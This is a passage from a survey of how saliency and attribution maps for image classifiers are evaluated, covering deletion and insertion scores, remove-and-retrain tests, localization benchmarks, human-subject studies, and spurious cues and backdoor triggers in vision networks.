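Researchers know which pixels cannot matter when they use synthetic scenes or rewired networks, but not when they use an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph, so there they test maps indirectly. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure the class score, retrain the network on images without those pixels, or check whether the map highlights the object.

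### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two widely used scores along with RISE. For an image with N pixels, they are

deletion = (1/N) Σ_k f(photograph with its top k pixels replaced by a filling)
insertion = (1/N) Σ_k f(filling with the top k pixels of the photograph restored)

where f is the class probability and k runs from 1 to N. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose an image has four patches, and removing them in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The deletion score is 0.1. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, its score is 0.375. Only the order of the pixels counts, so two maps that look quite different can get the same score.

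"Deletion" can refer to different tests. In their deletion test, Wróbel and colleagues remove the least important pixels first, so a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible.

The two scores can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on correctly classified images, including a sample of 5,000 from ImageNet. These are some of the ResNet-50 results from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*:

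| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients along random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that coarse maps restore confidence quickly but cover a lot of irrelevant image area. The shape of the removed area probably matters too. In the insertion test, a coarse map restores a whole dog's head at once, which is easier to recognize than the isolated dots restored by a speckled map. In the deletion test, removing those dots damages texture all over the picture, while removing a coarse region leaves most of the picture intact.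 The last row supports this explanation, because integration along random directions beat Grad-CAM on deletion by a factor of two, even though Kowsar and colleagues included it as a lower bound.

Some studies combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. On this network, the result is slightly higher for SmoothGrad (0.481) than for Grad-CAM (0.465), although SmoothGrad does not have the best score on either test alone.

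A method can also score very well on deletion by searching directly for the removal order that changes the prediction most. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues discuss this problem in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, citing work by Wang and Wang. The resulting order may exploit the classifier's reaction to damaged pictures instead of showing how the classifier handles intact ones.

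The learned masker of Schinagl and colleagues is close to such a search because it trains on both the deletion and insertion scores. With three extra training steps on each test image, it had the best scores of ten methods on ViT-B/16, at 0.122 for deletion and 0.649 for insertion. TIS, which removes subsets of tokens and does not train on these scores, reached 0.638 on insertion. In the average-drop test, which multiplies the picture by the map, TIS was slightly better, at 11.2% against 12.5%. The masker's advantage therefore depends partly on the choice of test. Mask had the same kind of advantage in Fong and Vedaldi's blurring test.

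### Removing pixels and retraining

The class score may fall after deletion simply because the picture looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which is to train a new network on the altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
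2. Replace a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and percentage. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not supply. If it does not, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the same information may have been present elsewhere in the image. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy might not drop until every redundant copy is removed.

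Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Cai and colleagues reproduced this on three sets of small images. They removed 90% of the pixels and retrained networks on the altered images. The networks were more accurate when the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients determined which pixels to remove than when the pixels were chosen at random.

Grad-CAM did better in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where it was among the three best methods on CIFAR-10. Integrated Gradients did poorly there despite satisfying the axioms it was designed around. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the same dataset and included extremal perturbations, the successor to Mask that fixes the area in advance. With Integrated Gradients and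 guided backpropagation, accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best, slightly ahead of InputIBA, the paper's own method.

The study suggested that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations may have led because their maps are smooth. When it smoothed the InputIBA maps, they did about as well as the other two. If we remove every other pixel of a photograph in a chequerboard pattern, a new network can fill in each gap from its neighbours and lose very little. Removing the same number of pixels in one solid block may erase a whole object. ROAR therefore favours maps that mark solid regions, even when a speckled map has identified the pixels that the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias of this kind towards blurry maps.

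The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map traces a bird exactly and the tester paints the highlighted area grey, a retrained network can learn to recognize birds by the grey, bird-shaped hole. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the test gives the map a bad score even though the map is correct.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD to prevent this leak. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area much harder to see. Because the altered pictures also look less strange, ROAD does not retrain the classifier. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD is still biased towards smooth, blurred maps. Cai and colleagues add that changing how removed pixels are filled can be unfair to methods that use a baseline. For example, Integrated Gradients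 with a black baseline explains the difference between the photograph and a black image, but ROAD tests it by filling in neighbouring colours.

### Pixels with negative scores

Cai and colleagues trace much of ROAR's poor result for gradient methods to the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with strongly negative values stay in the picture until the end. These pixels often lie on the object, and a new network can learn from them.

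A pixel can get a negative value even if it raises the logit of the right class. Suppose three classes, "kite", "eagle" and "plane", all have logits of 0 and so probabilities of 1/3. A patch of wing adds 1 to the logit for "kite", 3 to the logit for "eagle" and nothing to the logit for "plane". The probability of "kite" falls to

e¹ / (e¹ + e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.11

An explanation of the probability correctly gives the wing a negative value for "kite". But if the tester removes everything else and trains a network on what remains, the wing is still good evidence of a kite for that network.

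One solution is to rank pixels by magnitude. In one example, with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, this lowered the retrained network's accuracy to 6% below the result for random removal, so maps that had failed the test now passed it. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so high accuracy is a good result. To save time, they also retrain only the classification head, using 10% of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it stays closer to the original question because most of the explained network remains unchanged.

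Each method's score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest magnitudes. A larger area is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

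Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but was close to random on Swin-T, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the straight path from the baseline to the image may run through a region where the network's response is flat, or that effects may cancel along the path. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero, the gradient is 0 everywhere on the path. Both inputs therefore get an attribution of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off the straight path.

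This revised test is also circular. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would beat SmoothGrad, and they treat a test result that matches this expectation as evidence that the test works. They also fill the removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. The test did not include Grad-CAM or any method that removes regions.

### Does the map fall on the object?

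Localization tests compare the map with the position of the object. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls on the object, and the method's score is the share of images with a hit. The energy version measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object, like mass accuracy in the tests on synthetic scenes.

Both versions need the object's area to be defined by either a rectangular box or an exact outline, and this choice can change the result completely. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines. On average, the boxes cover 59% of the image and the outlined areas cover 18%. A random point therefore lands in the box about 60% of the time, and a uniform map gets an energy score of 0.18 with outlines.

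Scoring against boxes also favours compact maps near the centre. The objects in these photographs tend to be large and central, so a program that marked one bright dot in the middle of every picture would score highly without using a classifier. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs usually peak well inside such a box, and the score does not fall if the rest of the blob covers the background.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

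The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is unusually broad. It covers six gradient methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME, and two methods that work only on transformers with a particular kind of attention. The eight networks, or backbones, include a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Swin-B limits attention to windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of tokens that each token attends to, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention. The two EfficientViT models use linear attention, which omits softmax and takes less computation.

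Each cell below gives the pointing game score with boxes, followed by the energy score with exact outlines.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.43 |
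| MaxViT-S | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.27 |

Grad-CAM looks nearly perfect on five networks when scored against boxes, but its highest score against outlines is 0.60, which no other method exceeds on any network. On Swin-B, the peak of its map always falls inside the box, but almost half of the map lies outside the object. VarGrad, which maps the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, beats Grad-CAM on three networks, ties with it on two and loses on three.

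VarGrad's advantage over SmoothGrad may arise partly because computing a variance involves squaring, which concentrates a map on its highest values, as in the tests on synthetic scenes. On ResNet-50, VarGrad leads SmoothGrad by 0.12 on the energy score but by only 0.01 in the pointing game, where only the position of the peak counts. Squaring can't explain every result, because the two methods tie on ViT-B/16 even though VarGrad's maps are much more concentrated there.

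Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both scores. Its peak falls inside the box less often than a random point would, and its example heatmaps scatter towards the corners of the picture. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole feature map. On 20 images, the strength of the final features varied about half as much from place to place in EfficientViT as in Swin (0.29 against 0.56). Grad-CAM depends heavily on the layer, so an earlier one might work better, but Nishankar and colleagues tried only the last feature map.

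A method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. Across pairs of networks, the average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. These rankings come from the pointing game with boxes, where eight of the eleven applicable methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50. The order among such close scores is partly arbitrary, which lowers the correlation, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

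The benchmark has only eight networks, so it can't reliably detect small differences between methods. Two methods' average ranks must differ by more than 5.34 places out of 11 to be significantly different. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, where it is significantly better than the plain gradient and gradient times input but not significantly better than Grad-CAM.

The comparison between families has other limits. Nishankar and colleagues ran the methods with a single random seed. Their networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some differences may reflect size instead of design. They computed energy scores with outlines only for the four methods in the table, plus gradient times input and Grad-CAM++, so these scores do not cover Integrated Gradients or any method that removes parts of the image.

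They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. Suppose a map gives a dog a value of 6 and a nearby cat −4, because the cat counts against "dog". If we count only positive values, the score is 6/6 = 1. With absolute values, it is 6/10 = 0.6. Taking absolute values therefore lowers the scores of methods that report evidence against a class, but doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which has already discarded that evidence.

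### Faithfulness correlation

Localization scores show where a map falls, not whether the network used that area. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness correlation. This test replaces a random set of pixels S, adds up their attributions φ_i, and repeats the process with other sets to calculate

corr(Σ_{i in S} φ_i, f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

A high correlation means that sets of pixels with large attributions cause large drops in the score. But all the average correlations were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

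The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, and scattered changes that small may have little to do with the evidence for the class. There were also only 20 sets per image. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 ≈ 0.23, which is similar to the reported spread between images of 0.22 to 0.25. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of each pixel's effect. If one pixel contributes 2 to the score and another −2, removing the first lowers the score and removing the second raises it, but the test uses an attribution of 2 for both. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful.

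A related measure had the same difficulty in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues. Infidelity adds a random disturbance e to the image and compares the change in the score with the change that the map predicts:

infidelity = E[(e·φ − (f(x) − f(x − e)))²]

On ResNet-50, all 11 methods had infidelity scores between 0.075 and 0.090, with a standard deviation across images of about 0.18. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before the test. This removes the sign and size of the predicted change, which infidelity is supposed to check. Even the exact gradient of a linear classifier, which would otherwise have an infidelity of zero, would fail after rescaling.

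### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity measures how far a map can move when the image changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x + e) − φ(x)‖, over disturbances e no longer than r

A low value means a stable map, but a map that never changes gets a perfect score. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, had the best score on ViT-B/16 (0.090). Its maps were nearly flat, and their peaks fell inside the bounding box only 64% of the time. RISE had the best average stability rank across the eight networks, and its maps were also very diffuse.

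Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50, at 0.19, but scored 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues trace the high score to the method's formula, which divides by a sum of higher derivatives. When that sum is close to zero, a tiny change can turn 1/0.01 = 100 into 1/(−0.01) = −100. They argue that this happens mainly when every token attends to every other token. Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B and PVT-v2, where attention is more restricted. In a rerun on 100 images with ViT-B/16, a few failures raised the mean to 18.1, while the median was 2.0. The worst image scored 523.

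Software details can affect the score as much as the method does. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main experiment but averaged 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the software and the layer chosen.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

On ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues found SmoothGrad the least stable of 11 methods, at 0.773, and Grad-CAM the second least stable, at 0.575. But in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, both were among the three most stable methods on the same kind of network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM the most stable of the methods they tested.

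One possible reason is that the formula above doesn't divide by the size of the map, so a broad map with many high values can change more in absolute terms than a map with a few bright pixels. Kowsar and colleagues also found that occlusion scored exactly zero on ResNet-50, which they attribute to its fixed sliding window. But a fixed procedure isn't enough to explain a map that never changes, because the plain gradient is just as deterministic and scored 0.477.

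Their overall rankings also need caution. They draw on six scores, two of which track the network's response as the highest-ranked regions are restored to the picture. One measures the network's confidence and the other whether its answer is correct, yet the published ImageNet tables give identical values for both. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 also differs between the main paper (2.67) and the supplement (4.50). The separate insertion and deletion scores are easier to interpret.

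Even those scores conflict between studies. On a base-size vision transformer, Kowsar and colleagues measured an insertion score of 0.525 for Grad-CAM and 0.404 for Integrated Gradients. Schinagl and colleagues got 0.498 for Grad-CAM and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16, and Grad-CAM had the worst insertion and deletion scores of the methods they compared. Schinagl and colleagues averaged over three fillings and included misclassified photographs, while Kowsar and colleagues used only correct predictions. The layer chosen for Grad-CAM may also have differed. No experiment has separated these causes, so neither result supports a general claim about Grad-CAM on transformers.

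Wróbel and colleagues tested LeGrad, which adds up gradients with respect to attention maps, on a transformer trained with the self-supervised method DINO. LeGrad had the second-best energy score with boxes (82.3%) but the worst result on grids of several photographs (29.0%). When the box surrounds a single object, any map that highlights the object scores well. On a grid, the map must highlight only the object that belongs to the class, so a method that highlights every object will do well on the first test and badly on the second.

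The cut-off for what counts as highlighted can have a similar effect. Su and Luo rescaled maps to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. On ImageNet, 91% of the area highlighted by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation lay on the object, the best result of four methods, but that area covered only 22% of the object, the worst. Their own method, BiCAM, showed the reverse pattern, with 59% of its highlighted area on the object and 93% of the object covered. BiCAM keeps negative values, which changes the effect of the cut-off. If a map runs from −1 to 1, rescaling turns a weak positive value of 0.1 into 0.55, so it counts as highlighted, whereas in a map that already runs from 0 to 1 the same value stays at 0.1 and does not count.

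### The place of Mask and feature visualization

None of these 2026 benchmarks includes Mask, whose slow search makes it time-consuming to add. Even occlusion took 11 seconds per image in Nishankar and colleagues' tests, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. The evidence on Mask therefore comes mostly from older studies with different networks and scores. Mask did worse than Grad-CAM in the pointing game on COCO and in the Score-CAM comparison. The CIFAR-10 retraining test is more favourable to this kind of method, but it used extremal perturbations instead of Mask and favours smooth maps.

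Feature visualization can't take part in any of these tests, because it does not produce a map of a photograph.

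## Tests with people and with planted faults

Experiments with people can include feature visualization, because they measure only whether a picture helps someone do a task. The task may be to predict the network's answer, to catch its mistakes, or to find a fault that researchers have planted in it. A method can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another.

The experiments with people described here date from 2016 to 2023. Most of them used older networks, such as AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNets, so they can't show how well people would do with the networks of 2026.

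### Recognizing the class and the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks. In one, they took photographs containing two kinds of labelled object and made pictures that each explained one of the two classes. They asked 43 workers which class each picture depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53.33% with DeconvNet. Multiplying either picture by the Grad-CAM map raised the figure to 61.23%. Guessing would give about 50%, so only the two versions that included Grad-CAM did much better than guessing. The experiment did not test the Grad-CAM heatmap alone.

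In the other experiment, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both networks classified correctly. The workers saw one explanation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed "slightly more reliable". The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

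The workers therefore picked out the better network from the explanations alone. But the experiment compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether the workers rated VGG-16 higher because its reasons were better or because its pictures were sharper. Guided backpropagation produced most of the effect, even though its pictures barely change with the class being explained.

### Catching the network's mistakes

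A harder task is to decide whether a particular answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 people a photograph with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people saw only these, while others also saw one kind of explanation. As a control, one group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the image, as measured by the network's activations.

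One experiment used ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and a separate one used photographs of dog breeds. A third of the images were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third had been altered imperceptibly to cause a mistake.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
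| Extremal perturbations | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so a map that did not depend on the classifier was about as useful as one that explained it. The similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbations (the successor to Mask) or the similar photographs did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

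Such a high share of mistakes is unusual, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for the unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. The map of the eye-catching object also helped, so heatmaps may help simply by drawing attention to the object.

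On dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.14% of the time. Most of these people were probably worse than the network at telling dog breeds apart, and a bright patch on a dog's body doesn't show which feature separates two breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps seemed too noisy to be useful, so the study can't compare Grad-CAM with end-to-end gradients. They also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.67%.

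When people see class names, they can draw on what they already know, which makes it hard to tell how much they learn from the explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) therefore hid the names. Its 19 studies, each with 50 different participants, covered Grad-CAM and three methods for networks designed to be easier to interpret. When participants saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions on photographs of birds, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

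In a second task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes of the same photograph. They had to choose the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Images and question | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: which class did the network predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
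| ImageNet: which class is correct? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: which class did the network predict? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, people could often tell from the maps which class it had predicted, but not which class was correct. This is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM, because a faithful map of a wrong answer shows the evidence behind that answer, which can look reasonable. An explanation reveals a mistake only if the viewer knows enough about the subject to see that the evidence is bad.

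People still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Both studies also checked whether earlier localization tests predict how useful a map is to people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and three localization scores, including the pointing game. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between a map's localization scores and people's confidence in the prediction. A map that highlights the object accurately is therefore not much more likely to help someone judge the prediction.

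### Predicting the network's answer

People may use an explanation to learn a general rule about the network and apply it to new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and one kind of explanation, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without any explanation. Removing the explanation during the test matters because a map that encoded the answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

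A method's usefulness is the ratio

P(correct prediction after training with explanations) / P(correct prediction after training without them)

combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. As a control, some participants saw a map of visually striking regions, computed without the network.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks, each with a different network. They trained the first network on biased photographs of huskies and wolves so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, to tell them apart. The second separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third, an ordinary ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

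| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased network. By the last round, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanations. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. On the leaves, the significant improvements came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. A likely reason is that a coarse map is enough to separate an animal from the snow around it, but showing veins and leaf edges takes finer detail.

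No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show where to look but not what to look for. As support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

Their results also cast doubt on deletion scores as a guide to usefulness. Across the tasks, methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so.

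### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Feature visualization is meant to show what a feature map responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the standard feature visualization procedure or photographs from ImageNet.

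In the main experiment, ten participants answered with 82% accuracy when shown synthetic images and 92% when shown photographs. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 participants, and people with experience of neural networks did no better than others. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

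Synthetic images therefore contain useful information, but photographs contain more of the information needed for this task. The task may favour photographs because participants can match them with other photographs that look similar. The task was also as easy as possible, since one of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom.

Synthetic images should be more likely to help when the task is to separate a cause from something that merely occurs with it, as in the earlier example of the dog and the lawn. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90-pixel square covering a different place. Participants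 had to choose which copy activated the unit more.

People were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic ones. But they did about as well, at 66% or 67%, with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers who had designed the task did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time.

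In this experiment, combining synthetic images with photographs brought no measurable benefit over either kind alone, although researchers often recommend looking at both together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their squares had a fixed size and shape and might not have exactly covered the part that drives a unit. The results also varied a lot between units.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later examined whether the advantage of photographs over synthetic images is specific to GoogLeNet. They used much the same task as Borowski and colleagues and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images wherever they compared the two.

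Adversarial training made the synthetic images from a ResNet-50 clearer and, as that would suggest, significantly more helpful. This narrowed the gap with photographs, but photographs still helped far more. Model size and training data made little difference. People found units in a vision transformer and in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, slightly harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time.

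Zimmermann and colleagues warn that even the 80% is optimistic, because people's accuracy fell dramatically when they were tested on photographs with less extreme activations. This fall is unsurprising, since Geirhos and colleagues proved that one can infer little about a unit's other responses from the images that activate it most.

### Cues planted in the training data

A planted fault, such as the bias in the husky classifier, has a known answer, so it is a stricter test than asking people whether an explanation seems helpful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin earlier used the same idea with LIME and found that explanations made people less likely to trust a network that relied on snow. In their version, Colin and colleagues found that people can also learn to predict what such a network will do.

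Grad-CAM has helped find a similar fault that nobody planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network classified only 82% of new test images correctly. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors without changing the number of images, accuracy rose to 90%. Without a comparison, the example can't show that the maps were necessary. A list of the mistakes, which included many female doctors labelled as nurses, would have pointed to the same problem.

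In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested several kinds of planted fault. Attribution maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, but could not reliably identify training images with wrong labels. People judging whether a network was defective made little use of the maps. They relied mainly on the predicted labels, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

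These tests are easier than real debugging if the user already suspects a particular cue. A user who suspects snow can look for highlighted snow, but one with no suspicion has to notice what the highlighted regions have in common and then decide whether it is a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested did not reliably reveal a cue the user didn't know about.

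Results were worst for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. A heatmap can highlight the background, but it cannot show that the blur is what matters. Attribution methods also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not rely on. A user could therefore miss a real fault or waste time correcting one that doesn't exist.

A map can reflect a network's dependence on the background of a photograph only loosely. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost in Context* by changing the backgrounds of photographs from nine broad classes. They explained each network's top prediction with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. Putting the objects in front of backgrounds from randomly chosen classes lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 83.8%, but the share of attribution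 on the background stayed fairly stable. Backgrounds painted black also received more attribution than expected. In one example, the network's prediction matched the lakeside setting, while Grad-CAM highlighted a sofa.

Replacing the background and counting the mistakes is a direct test and more informative here than any of the maps, but the tester first has to think of the background as a possible cause.

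### Triggers that ordinary photographs lack

A spurious cue such as snow appears in ordinary photographs, so anyone who examines enough of them will find it. A trojan, or backdoor, is harder to find. An attacker trains the network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small sticker, and to behave normally otherwise. A user who has never seen the trigger has no image containing it to which they could apply an explanation method.

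Suppose the logit of the attacker's chosen class is

S = u + 10 max(0, z − 5)

where u is the ordinary evidence for the class and z measures how closely any part of the image resembles the sticker. On a normal photograph, z might be 1. The second term is then 0, and it stays at 0 if any pixel changes slightly, so the gradient gives no sign of the trojan. Deleting regions doesn't help, because no region contains the sticker. If a channel in the last layer detects the sticker, its feature map is blank, so it adds nothing to the Grad-CAM map. All three explanations can be entirely correct for this photograph.

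On a photograph with the sticker, z might be 8. The second term then adds 30 to the logit, the gradient with respect to z is 10, and covering the sticker removes the whole 30. An attribution map can locate the trigger in this case, but only because the user already has an image containing it.

Feature visualization has no such requirement. A search for an image that maximizes S can produce the sticker, because in this example the logit grows without limit as z increases. The user can run the search for every class without knowing which one the attacker chose.

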